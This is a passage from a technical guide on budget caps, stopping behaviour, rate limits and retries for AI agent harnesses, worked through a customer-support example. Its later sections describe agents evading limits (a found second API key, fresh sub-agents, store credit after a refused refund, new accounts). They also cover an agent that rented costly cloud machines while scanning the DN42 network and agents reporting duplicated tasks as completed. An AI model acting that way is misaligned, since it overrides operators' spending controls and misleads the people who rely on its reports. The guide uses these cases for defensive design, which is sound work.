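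Whether that is worth doing depends on the hard limit already in place. In the earlier example of 100 difficult tickets, 28 runs would fail under a $5 cap, at a total cost of $102. Saving 28% to 64% of that would be worth $29 to $65, but losing 1.6 to 4.2 successes at $12 each would cost $19 to $50, so the desk would gain a little or nothing. With no cap, the failed runs would cost $275, and the same early stopping would save $77 to $176.

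But the models in Lin and colleagues' tests recognized failure late. In runs that were going to fail, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they reported likely failure only in the last fifth. Models also tend to underestimate the resources a task will need, so an agent that sets its own budget will often set it too low. If the agent can also raise that budget, the budget doesn't limit it. Training helps only partly. It raised a small model's accuracy on the yes-or-no feasibility judgment from about 25% to 90%, but the model's estimated range for the resources still needed contained the true figure less than half the time.

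An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment. It holds even if a customer writes in a ticket that the budget has been raised. It can also cover things that a token countdown leaves out, such as refunds and rented servers. An operator who can't both enforce a limit and tell the model its budget should enforce the limit.

If a company both tells the model a budget and enforces a limit, the limit should be higher than the budget. The company can base the budget on the value of a success and the cost of past runs, and the limit on the loss it can bear. For the difficult tickets, the budget came to about $4 a run and the limit to about $5. The desk can tell the model $4 and enforce $5, which leaves $1 for writing a reply or a handover note.

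The harness has to convert the $4 into whatever the model's countdown uses. If the support agent writes 500 tokens per turn, it reaches $4 at about turn 77, when it has used about 190,000 tokens by Anthropic's method of counting. The desk then has to work out where the $5 limit really stops the agent, because that depends on how the harness enforces it:

| How the harness enforces $5 | Last call it allows | Spent by then | State of the 190,000-token countdown |
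|---|---|---|---|
| adds up costs after each call | 92 | $5.07 | used up 15 turns earlier |
| reserves the worst case before each call | 72 | $3.68 | 12,000 tokens left |

With worst-case reservations, the harness stops the agent while the model still has tokens left in its task budget, so the agent never writes the handover note. The desk can lower the task budget to about 150,000 tokens, which the agent reaches at turn 61, or reserve less by assuming that the cache is working.

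Because the countdown will probably change how the agent works, the desk needs a new sample of runs with both limits on. If many runs still reach the enforced limit, the model isn't adjusting to the budget or the budget is too close to the limit. If the agent often stops without finishing and has more than half of its tokens left, the desk should raise the stated budget or remove it, and keep the $5 limit unchanged.

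## What happens when the cap is reached mid-task

An enforced limit can stop an agent between any two steps of a task. Suppose a company charged a customer $49 twice during a move to a new plan and failed to transfer 12,000 of the customer's reports. The agent at the company's support desk needs six steps to fix both problems, and stopping after each step leaves a different situation.

| Last step finished | What the stop leaves | What can go wrong next |
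|---|---|---|
| 1. rents a server to rebuild the reports | a server running and a customer without help | charges build up until someone finds the server |
| 2. refunds $49 | the customer has the money, but the account doesn't show it | the next agent or employee refunds it again |
| 3. records the refund | the reports are missing and the server is running | the customer hears nothing |
| 4. copies the reports into the account | the server is still running | charges build up as before |
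| 5. deletes the server | the problem is fixed, but the customer doesn't know | the customer writes again, which starts a new run |
| 6. emails the customer | a finished ticket | nothing |

Stopping in the middle of a step can be worse. If the agent has copied 7,000 reports when it stops, a new run that starts over may create 7,000 duplicates. If it stops just after the harness has sent the refund request, nobody knows whether the customer got the money.

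Recording an action before taking it reduces the harm. If the agent writes "refund started" in the account before it sends the money, a stop partway through leaves a note for someone to check instead of an unrecorded payment.

### What the next run does with half-finished work

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) estimates that agents that carry on from a half-finished change make things worse 24.6% of the time. The study used recorded runs in which agents wrote short programs to act in simulated apps, mostly a shop, and some programs failed after part of their changes had taken effect. The agent then did harm in 30 of the 143 cases that the researchers could judge, and the 24.6% estimate corrects for how they drew the sample. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something that had already worked. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such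 as ordering the wrong product. No agent repaired the damage before the run ended. Ordinary code errors caused these failures, so the rate after a cap could be different, but the agent would still have to work out which changes it had already made.

The model can't be relied on to recognise when it is repeating an operation. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov gave the agent a tool that rejected any operation number that had already been used, but the model gave the repeated operation a new number. The support desk would do better to tie each refund to the original charge, so that the payment tool can reject a second refund of the same charge.

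Another approach is to hold back changes until the end. *Cordon* (2026) describes a harness that delays irreversible actions until the whole task has passed its checks, so that if the run stops earlier, its changes can be undone. Undoing them took a median of 4 milliseconds, and all 15 tests of resuming a run passed. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) also try to reverse actions that have already taken effect, where possible. For the support ticket, the refund and the email could wait until the end, but the server couldn't, because the agent needs it to rebuild the reports.

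Systems that can undo an agent's changes are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works. Even these systems can't recall a payment or a message once it has gone out. Someone still has to compare what the agent did with what the records show.

### Ways to stop

| Way to stop | Main advantage | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| cut off at once | limits the damage if the agent is doing harm | a step is half done, and its outcome may be unknown |
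| finish the current call | the last action has a known result | the run ends slightly over the cap, often with no answer |
| keep back part of the budget | the agent can clean up and report | the reserve runs out, or the forced answer is wrong |
| pause and ask a person | no work is lost, and a person can judge the case | nobody replies, or somebody always says yes |
| continue with a cheaper model | the customer still gets a reply | replies get worse, and spending goes on |

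Stopping a run immediately makes sense when it is harming someone, for example by sending wrong emails to customers. It saves little on model costs, since the provider may still charge for what the model had already written. It can also make the agent lose its place in the task. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) tested a cap on tool calls that ended an agent's program partway through a loop. Even when the harness passed the program's variables to the next turn, the loop didn't continue from where it had stopped.

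When a run reaches its cap during a model call, the harness usually lets the call finish, but it must then decide whether to carry out any action the model requested. Suppose the model's last response requests a refund and also takes the run past its cap. The harness can issue the refund, though no model will read the confirmation, or refuse it, which leaves a request at the end of the history that was never carried out. Either is acceptable if the harness records which one happened.

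A run that hits its cap can use its whole budget and deliver nothing. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models jobs such as judging millions of search results, with a budget of 5 million tokens. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the budget, and eight of those left no output file. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and the instructions warned them that the harness would stop them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would monitor the budget, then started a script that made thousands of model calls one after another and soon used it up.

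Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without the stop. On one task, detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 47 of the 60 runs still did clearly worse than the same model answering items one at a time, compared with 48 before. The larger budget greatly improved a few runs and barely changed the rest. An agent that writes a rough output file early and then improves it would at least have something to deliver when it is stopped.

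*AgentStop* (2026) lists switching to a cheaper model as one option for stopped runs, along with restarting from a checkpoint and combining several partial solutions. The new model has none of the history in its cache, so its first call can cost more than another call to the old model. After 92 turns, the support agent's next call to Fable 5.2 costs about 7 cents. A model that charges $1 per million input tokens would need about 19 cents to read the same history, so the switch saves money only if the run lasts another three or four turns. The continued run also needs its own cap.

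### Keeping back money for closing work

Reserving a few tokens for the final answer can turn a missing answer into a usable one. Chang, Gao and colleagues (*Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget*, 2026) gave two small open models 2,048 tokens for each of 100 arithmetic word problems. If a model had no answer with 64 tokens left, the harness inserted a short phrase that ended its reasoning and asked for the final answer.

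| Model | No answer, without the reserve | No answer, with it | Correct, without the reserve | Correct, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0 | 82 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 12 | 0 | 80 | 87 |

The reserve came out of the original budget, so total usage did not rise, and no answer that had been correct became wrong. A repeat with different random choices gained 7 and 10 points. But 11 of the 26 recovered answers were wrong. A support agent that has to answer at the last moment may also be wrong, so its closing message should tell the customer what it has done and who will follow up, and leave the diagnosis to a person.

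In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), the harness stops a tool-using agent's search if the agent has no answer yet and has either used all its tool calls or has less than a set share of its token budget left. The model must then answer from what it has found.

Suppose the desk gives the agent $5.00 for the ticket about the missing reports and reserves $0.60 of it. The harness adds up costs after each call and ends normal work once spending reaches $4.40. Spending reaches $4.42 after call 83, when the refund has been issued but not recorded and the server is still running.

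| Closing call | Cost | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 84. delete the server | $0.07 | $4.49 |
| 85. record the refund | $0.07 | $4.56 |
| 86. email the customer that a person will restore the reports | $0.07 | $4.63 |
| 87. write a 1,500-token report for the staff | $0.11 | $4.74 |

At $4.40, the harness tells the model to start no new work and refuses any tool call that isn't on a short closing list. It should leave the tool descriptions in the prompt unchanged, because removing them would empty the cache. Call 84 would then read 171,000 tokens at full price, costing $1.37, more than twice the reserve. The same happens if the cache has expired, so a harness that reserves the worst-case cost before every call would refuse the first closing call.

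A safer design closes the run with a fresh, short prompt that contains the ticket and the harness's list of every change the agent made. If that prompt is 8,000 tokens long, the four closing calls cost about 24 cents in total, however long the run was. The harness can do some of the closing work without a model, such as deleting the servers the agent rented, if it has a list of them.

The reserve leaves the agent 83 working calls instead of 92. If the costs of the 100 difficult tickets vary by as much as Smékal measured, about one run in the sample would have succeeded after spending between $4.40 and $5.00, which is worth $12 to the desk. With the same variation, about 17 runs would reach the $4.40 limit: the 15 that cost $8 or more, and about two of the $3 runs that turned out more expensive than usual. The reserve therefore pays for itself if closing each of these 17 runs properly saves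 the staff around 70 cents' worth of time. A note that spares an employee two or three minutes of searching probably saves that much.

### Anthropic's session budgets

Anthropic can host an agent on its own servers, in what it calls a session. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that pauses the session when spending reaches it. The developer sets the cap in whole cents when creating the session. The total includes model tokens at list price, web searches at one cent each, and running time at eight cents an hour, so a discounted customer's session pauses before the actual bill reaches the cap.

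Anthropic's system compares the session's total cost with the cap before each model request. A request that starts below the cap runs to completion, so a session with a 50-cent cap can end at 53 cents. Each agent in a session has its own conversation, or *thread*, and all threads share one budget, so the session can exceed its cap by at most one request per thread. For ten threads at turn 100 of the support agent's loop, that is about 76 cents if all their histories are cached and about $16 if none are.

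When the total reaches the cap, every thread pauses before its next request. The session becomes idle with the reason "budget_reached", and Anthropic keeps its history and files. The session then accepts only a person's approval or refusal of a tool call, results from two kinds of tool, and interrupts, which do nothing if every thread has already paused. A tool that was running can therefore report its result, but the model doesn't read it until the session resumes. Anthropic rejects anything that would start new work, such as a user message. If one thread is waiting for a person's approval while another has paused at the cap, the session reports the pending approval first.

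Raising or removing the cap restarts the paused work automatically. The new cap has to exceed what the session has already spent, so after a stop at 53 cents, a cap of 52 cents fails. Because the reported total is rounded, Anthropic advises setting the new cap at least a cent above it. In Avilla's test run, the agent had written nothing when it paused at 12 cents. Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent finished its report at $1.83. Once a cap is removed, the session can't get it back.

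After a long pause, a small increase in the cap may allow only one more call. Suppose the support agent pauses at $5.07, after 92 calls, and a manager raises the cap to $6.00 the next morning. The cache has expired by then, so the next call has to read 189,000 tokens at full price and costs about $1.53. That brings the total to $6.60, and the session pauses again.

Pausing an agent at its cap protects only what is inside the session. Any server the agent rented elsewhere keeps running, and the customer keeps waiting.

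A developer can also set a budget on a *deployment*, which starts sessions automatically, for example on a schedule. Anthropic applies the cap to each session separately, so it doesn't limit the deployment's total. Anthropic refuses to create a session with a budget if any of the session's models has no list price, whereas Docker counts such models as free.

Developers who build their own pause feature have to save the conversation history and the amount spent. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test in which agents do AI research for 12 to 24 hours at a time, saves the whole conversation after every turn and rebuilds it when a run resumes. If a run crashes before its last cost is known, the harness counts the estimated cost as spent.

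Resuming is usually better than starting again. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a coding agent solved 47.3% of tasks with no cap and 28.7% under a cap of 75,000 tokens. When the harness abandoned runs after 20,000 tokens if they looked likely to fail, and started new ones under the same cap, the typical result fell to 20.7%. The new runs rarely had enough tokens left to finish.

### How a stop is reported

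| System | What the developer's program receives | How to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's session budgets | an idle session with the reason "budget_reached" | raise or remove the cap |
| Anthropic's agent kit | a result labelled as a budget or turn-limit error, with the cost but no answer | resume the saved session with a new limit |
| Docker's budgets | a message and the end reason "budget_exceeded" | edit the configuration |
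| OpenAI's agent kit | an error, unless the developer has prepared a final message | the developer's code decides |
| Codex's goal mode | a goal with the status "budget_limited" | the user sets a new goal or budget |

The Codex row comes from *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku, 2026), a third party's reading of the source code. When a goal uses up its budget, the harness adds a message about the limit to the model's input so the model can wrap up. The harness keeps "budget_limited" separate from "complete", which matters when counting finished tasks.

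When an agent stops with an error at its cap, the work it has already done can be lost. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes losing both the final answer and the last tool result whenever an agent hit its turn limit. Catching the error and trying once more produced the same error. OpenAI's *Running agents* now explains how to return a prepared message instead, but the message in its example only asks the user to narrow the request. *Agent error handling*, the documentation for another agent toolkit, Genkit, describes a more useful result for failed turns, which includes the tool results the agent had already received and the point from which the run can resume.

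Many programs also treat any error as temporary and retry automatically. If the support desk's program did this after a budget stop, it would start a new run with another $5.00 budget, and that run might refund the $49 a second time. The program has to check why the run stopped before it retries.

The most useful report for the people who take over separates what is done from what is uncertain. The test agents in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) had to end each task with a status of "completed", "partial" or "failed", a short summary, and a list of operations whose outcome they weren't sure of. If a ticket stopped during the copying, the report would list the status as partial, the refund as issued and recorded, 7,000 of 12,000 reports as copied, and the server as still running. The harness should fill in these facts from its own log, because the model may report them wrongly. The model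 can add what it was trying to do and what it would do next.

### Who may raise a cap

If a manager approves every request to raise the cap, the cap is only an alert sent at $3 while spending continues. In the desk's sample of 100 difficult tickets, a $3 cap stops 15 runs early. Raising the cap to $8 for all 15 in effect restores the $8 cap that the desk rejected as too expensive, and the manager also spends time on approvals.

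Raising one run's cap from $3 to $8 costs $5, and a success is worth $12, so the increase is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 5/12 (about 42%). Only four of the 15 stopped runs (27%) would succeed with the higher cap, so the manager needs a reason to think a particular run is more likely than average to succeed. For example, its fix may have passed its tests and only need to be installed. The request should show the amount spent, what the agent has finished and what remains.

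If most runs succeed after their cap is raised, the cap is too low. When Smékal doubled a turn limit for the runs that had hit it, 108 of 112 succeeded. An operator who sees a similar result should raise the limit for every run instead of approving each increase separately.

The person who approves a higher cap should be responsible for the budget, because someone who is only waiting for the result has little reason to refuse. The agent should have no part in the decision. In erbanku's account of Codex, the model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the harness can pause or resume it.

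A supervising program can also decide whether to raise the cap. Avilla describes a notification that Anthropic sends when a session reaches its cap, which can prompt this decision. If the program always raises the cap, the cap no longer limits the session, so the program needs its own ceiling and a limit on the number of raises, such as one per run.

Some runs should not be resumed after they stop. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives developers code that sets a budget for each support ticket. If a call is interrupted or its cost can't be confirmed, the code permanently blocks the run and never releases the money it had set aside. Raising the cap at that point would mean allowing more spending without knowing how much the run had already spent.

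At night there may be nobody to ask. The desk could have the harness wait 30 minutes for a reply and then spend the $0.60 reserve on closing the run. With a session budget, the desk would set the cap at $4.40 and have a supervising program raise it to $5.00. But raising the cap restarts the interrupted work, so the program would have to interrupt the agent immediately and then send the closing instructions. Otherwise the agent could spend the reserve copying more reports.

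## Rate limits, retries and backoff

The services an agent calls have their own *rate limits*, which cap the number of requests or tokens a caller can use per unit of time. When a service refuses a request because of a rate limit, the agent has to wait, change its plan or give up. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overruns, and badly designed retries can also keep an overloaded service from recovering.

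### How a token bucket works

Many services, including Anthropic's, enforce their limits with a *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits, not pieces of text. The bucket holds at most B permits, and the service adds r permits a second until the bucket is full. Each request takes one out, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In T seconds, a caller can use at most the B permits that were there at the start plus the rT that arrived since:

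most requests in T seconds = B + r × T

A limit of 60 requests a minute means r is 1 per second. If B is 60, a caller that has been idle can send 120 requests in the next minute, 60 of them at once. If B is 1, it can send 61, and one of two requests sent in the same second may fail. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 a minute as one a second, so a short burst can exceed the limit even if the minute's total is low. Limits on text tokens work the same way, except that each request takes one permit per text token.

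On the Scale tier, which the support desk needs, Anthropic's limits for Fable 5.2 are 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute. Input read from the cache doesn't count toward the input limit. A routine ticket uses 15,000 tokens of new input and 3,000 of output, at 500 per turn, so the limits allow about 267 routine tickets a minute. The desk receives 400 a day. But if 20 runs at turn 100 all resume after an outage and their caches have expired, their next calls need 4.06 million tokens of new input, which is over the limit.

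Rate limits do little to protect a budget. A runaway program that used the full input and output allowances would spend $64 a minute, or $3,840 an hour. Cache reads would add to that, because they are billed but don't count toward the limit.

### The 429 response and the Retry-After header

Every web response carries a three-digit status code, and 429 means "too many requests". The response may include a `Retry-After` header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic has several refusals that a program could easily confuse:

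| Refusal | Status code | Retry-After | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| too many requests or tokens per minute | 429 | usually | wait at least that long |
| usage grew too fast | 429 | yes | wait, then increase traffic gradually |
| the tier's monthly spending cap | 429 | never | stop until next month or get a higher limit |
| the customer's own monthly limit | 400 | not mentioned | stop until someone raises the limit |

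The limit on growth, which Anthropic calls a *ramp limit*, is the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step. If the desk starts 100 old tickets at once after a quiet night, it could hit this limit even though together they need only about 1.5 million tokens of new input, well under the normal limit of 4 million a minute.

A program that treats every 429 as temporary will keep retrying after the monthly cap is used up, until the first of the next month. Anthropic's software kits also retry this error, although no attempt can succeed before then. The harness can recognise a used-up cap from an error code in the response. Anthropic's responses also report how much of each rate limit remains and when it will be full again, so the harness can slow down before it reaches a limit.

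### Backoff and jitter

*Backoff* means waiting longer after each failed attempt before trying again. The wait usually doubles each time, up to a maximum. *Jitter* makes the wait partly random. One common formula is

wait before retry n = a random time between 0 and the smaller of cap and base × 2ⁿ⁻¹

With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds. Suppose a service refuses three agents at the same moment. The table shows when each would retry, in seconds after the refusal, for one set of random draws. The times don't include how long the calls take.

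| Retry | Longest wait | Every agent, without jitter | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

Without jitter, which is random variation in the retry delay, the three agents collide at every retry. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that when failed calls all back off to the same moment, they cause the overload again. Callers that start at different times can also synchronize. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, describes simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which this gradually happened to systems that sent periodic network messages. Random delays prevented it.

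A harness that receives a `Retry-After` of 20 seconds should wait the full 20 seconds and then add a random delay. A random wait alone can be too short, and without the added delay all the agents that received the same header would retry together.

Backoff can't create capacity. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of moving requests to another provider when one fails, describes 100 clients that switch at once to a provider allowing 15 requests a minute. When each client retried every two seconds, the provider never recovered. Longer, randomised waits fixed this in the study's own tests. But if the provider has a bucket of 15 permits and adds one every four seconds, the last client has to wait at least 340 seconds, whatever backoff formula it uses.

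Many default settings stop retries much sooner. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, makes three attempts by default, with waits of roughly 2 to 3 and then 4 to 6 seconds, or about nine seconds at most. In that time the same provider would accept at most 17 of the 100 requests, and at least 83 would fail. The operator has to choose the number of retries based on the expected wait.

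### When backoff is not enough

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. Callers retry each refused request a second later, so retries add 100 requests in the next second, then 200, then 300. If this continued for a minute, the server would be receiving about 16,100 requests a second because of an initial excess of 1%. Reducing normal traffic to 9,000 requests a second might not end the problem, since refusing requests also uses the server's resources.

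Backoff works well for a short spike because it spreads the load over time. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff helps with a long overload only if it reduces the total work. That depends on whether callers wait for one piece of work to finish before starting the next.

At the support desk, backoff slows down a single run because the run sends nothing else while it waits. But customers keep writing, and the harness starts a new run for every ticket, so having each run back off separately only postpones the load. To reduce it, the harness has to limit how many runs are active at once and queue the other tickets.

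### How retries multiply

Retries at different layers of a system multiply. Suppose the support desk's customer-lookup tool tries the database three times before it reports a failure. The harness runs the tool three times before it passes the error to the model, and the model requests the lookup three times before it stops. One failing lookup then causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. With four tries at each layer, it causes 64.

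The model's history, and possibly the harness's log, shows only three failures, although each run has made 27 calls to the database. With 100 active runs, the database gets 2,700 calls instead of 100, when it is least able to handle them. If each call times out after 30 seconds, each run also takes 13.5 minutes to establish that the database is down.

Developers can add layers of retries without noticing. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of LangChain4j, a toolkit that already retries ordinary model calls. A developer who wraps those calls in a general-purpose retry library nests one retry loop inside another. A gateway may also add its own retries, which the application's measurements miss because they cover only its calls to the gateway.

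The usual remedy is to retry at only one layer. *Handling Overload*, a chapter on Google's practice, recommends retrying at the layer directly above the failing one. If its retries fail, that layer returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above pass the error on. For an agent, this means the tool or the harness retries, and the model receives only the final result.

A shared deadline also helps. Google recommends setting one time limit at the top of the call chain and passing the remaining time down with each call. If the harness allows 30 seconds for a lookup and has used 7, the tool gets 23 seconds for all its attempts combined.

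### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A *retry budget* limits retries across many requests. In *Handling Overload*, a client gives up on a request after three attempts and retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a server is refusing nearly everything, three attempts per request almost triple the traffic, but the 10% rule limits it to about 1.1 times its original level.

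A token bucket can enforce such a budget. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) describes a version in which each successful call adds a tenth of a token and each retry takes a whole one. If the bucket holds ten tokens and every call starts to fail, the client retries ten times and then stops retrying. It still sends each new request once, so it detects when the service recovers.

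The bucket has to be shared to work well. In Brooker's simulations, when the same traffic came from many small clients, each client's full bucket lasted too long and the system behaved as if it had no retry budget. Each agent run is a small client like these. If 100 runs each start with ten tokens, they can make 1,000 retries during an outage, while a single ten-token bucket for the whole desk would allow ten.

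A *circuit breaker* stops all calls to a service after repeated failures and immediately returns an error instead. It usually lets a trial call through after a while to check whether the service has recovered. This saves time and money, but it can turn a partial failure into a complete one. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) gives the example of a database that stores different customers on different servers. If only the server for names from A to H is overloaded, the breaker either cuts off every customer or doesn't trip at all. Amazon prefers token buckets because it has found that breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery.

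Those objections matter less for a breaker inside one agent's run, because it cuts off only that run. The desk could refuse further calls to a tool after five failures in a row and tell the model to finish without it. The Mandiant case began with a failed tool, and a breaker that ended the run after five failures would probably have prevented most of the 15,000 calls.

### Errors that should not be retried

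Whether to retry depends on whether the same request could succeed later. The table's thresholds for 429 errors and overload come from *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which lists how a harness should handle each type of failure.

| Failure | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| malformed request (400) or wrong credentials (401) | never repeat it unchanged |
| no permission (403) | stop and tell a person |
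| 429 with a wait of a minute or less | wait the stated time, then retry a few times |
| 429 with a longer wait | switch to another model or stop, and give the person the expected time |
| 429 for a spent plan | never retry |
| overloaded service | retry with backoff, then use a backup |
| timeout while reading data | retry with backoff |
| timeout while sending, paying or changing something | retry only if a duplicate is impossible |

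Amazon notes that an error normally caused by a bad request can go away on its own once the system finishes updating. For example, a ticket the agent has just created may be "not found" for a few seconds.

Retrying an action after a timeout is dangerous because the action may already have taken effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested nine models on tasks such as charging customers and publishing posts. When software retried timeouts and server errors without telling the model, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Errors that clearly meant the action had not happened, including 429s, led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs.

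Checking before retrying helps only if the original request has finished. When it was still in progress, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate, almost always because they waited for a search index to update and the original request took longer than their wait. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

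An *idempotency key* prevents most duplicate actions. The caller attaches a unique key to each action, and the service carries out the action for that key at most once. When every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and no agent that reused its original key created a duplicate.

The harness should attach the idempotency key, because models can pick the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models the correct key and an invalid one after a timeout. Only GPT-5.6 Luna made mistakes. It used the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". A harness that generates one key per refund and reuses it for every attempt isn't affected by the prompt's wording.

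### What agents do when a tool fails

Small models often fail to retry a call when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models temporary errors such as a dropped connection. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did.

Larger models handle temporary errors well but have trouble with permanent ones. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools, with and without failures. With a prompt that warned of failures and suggested ways to recover, the models recovered from 81% of visible temporary errors but only 38% of visible permanent errors, which required them to find another tool or stop. Some kept trying one call after another without success.

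When the tool returned a plausible but wrong result instead of an error, recovery fell to about 28% for temporary faults and 18% for permanent ones. No retry rule in the harness would catch these faults, because nothing looks like a failure. The desk would need to check the results themselves, for example by rejecting a negative account balance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed. With temporary errors, it completed 49% without the warning in the prompt and 75.5% with it. The study tested models from the first half of 2026, and current ones may need less prompting. But among the open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size added about 18 percentage points to ordinary task success and only about 5 to recovery from errors.

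How the harness presents the error also matters. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the history and added a message after it that described the failure and what to do next. On the explicit errors in Zhu's test, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another set of tasks. When the failed call was missing from the history, Llama models got much worse at deciding whether to stop, so a harness shouldn't remove failed calls before the model sees them.

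Capable agents may not need automatic retries to succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a coding agent recovered by itself from all 102 temporary failures of its test environment, so allowing up to two automatic retries couldn't raise the recovery rate.

### Why the wait belongs in the harness

Even if the model would recover by itself, having it decide to wait costs money. On turn 100, the support agent spends about 4.5 cents to reread its history from the cache and write a short request to wait or try again. Three such turns cost about 13 cents, roughly half the cost of a routine ticket. A harness can wait without using any tokens. Many agents also have no tool for waiting, so the model can only call again a few seconds later. And when the 429 comes from the model's own provider, the model can't decide anything, because the call that would have run it was refused.

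If a wait outlasts the cache, the next call on turn 100 costs full price for the whole history, and all 203,000 tokens count toward the rate limit. For waits of more than a few minutes, the harness could instead save the ticket's state, end the run and later start a new one from a short summary.

The harness's message to the model should depend on how the retries went. If one worked, the model mostly needs the result. If all failed, the message should make clear that the harness has already retried, so the model doesn't start another round. For example, it could read "The customer database is overloaded. Three attempts over 40 seconds failed. Do not call it again in this run. Leave a note on the ticket and finish." If an action timed out but may have happened, the harness should report that, and the model shouldn't tell the customer that it succeeded or failed until somebody has checked.

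Automatic retries, including those of model calls, should also count toward the run's budget.

### Changing the plan or getting around the limit

After a refusal, a good agent often does something else instead of retrying. If the live search tool is over its limit, the support agent can answer from the help articles it has already read, or tell the customer that a person will follow up.

An agent can also try to get around a limit. It might use a second API key it finds in a settings file, start a sub-agent with a fresh allowance, or query the database directly when the lookup tool refuses. If the refund tool refuses a payment over the daily total, the agent might issue the same amount as store credit. These workarounds resemble the resourcefulness that tests of failure recovery reward. In Zhu's tasks, switching to an equivalent tool counts as success, which is right when a tool is broken.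 But an agent trained on tasks like these might treat a refusal as if the tool were broken.

Whether an agent may switch accounts when it reaches a limit depends on who authorised the switch. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* gives rules for moving to the user's next account when one plan runs out, and then to a backup. This is an ordinary fallback if the user set up those accounts for this purpose and the provider's terms allow it. An agent that opens a new account on its own to keep working is evading the limit.

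The harness can help the model tell faults from refusals by using separate messages for them. For a fault, it can list the alternatives the model may use. For a refusal, it should name the limit, state that the limit applies however the agent tries to get the same result, and identify whom to ask for an exception. It should also log what the agent does after a refusal. A program can easily spot a refused refund followed by a store credit of the same amount to the same customer, and a person should review the credit before it goes out.

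## Limits on machines and cloud resources

Some services that agents call rent out machines, which cost money until someone deletes them. In May 2026, such charges from a day's work on a hobby project left one agent's operator with a bill of more than $6,500.

### The DN42 incident

DN42 is a private network that hobbyists run to practise with the technology behind the internet. The fullest account of the incident is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). On May 9, an account called JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators to register it. It introduced itself as an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network, and said it had a deadline because its AWS key would expire the following week. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide, and some suspected that an index meant scanning everybody's machines.

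The agent then submitted its plan. According to InfoQ, it had chosen five m8g.12xlarge machines, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and functions that run on demand. Each machine has 48 virtual processors and, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M8g Instances*, 192 GiB of memory. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

No hardware could have completed the full scan, because the block holds about 2¹²⁰ addresses. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account, repeats a volunteer's rough estimate that scanning one subnet of 2⁶⁴ addresses would take around a thousand years at 100 gigabits a second. The agent had created the machines anyway, and it told the volunteers that the machines were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

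It also repeatedly deployed its template, a file that lists cloud resources for AWS to create together. Each new deployment added another set. After about a day, the operator noticed charges on a credit card and stopped the agent. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later cut to $1,894.

Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a seller of agent controls, points out that the operator self-reported both the bill and its cause. The public record also doesn't show whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the case is evidence of a missing control, not a failed one.

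The prices suggest that the original plan accounts for little of the bill. Vantage's *m8gn.12xlarge* lists a price of $3.492 an hour for a related machine type with the same number of processors and a faster network connection. At that price, five machines cost $419 a day, about a fifteenth of the bill. The rest must have come from the duplicates and other charges, such as data traffic, which some volunteers tried to run up on purpose.

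Different limits would have applied at different points:

| What happened | Limit that could have applied | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
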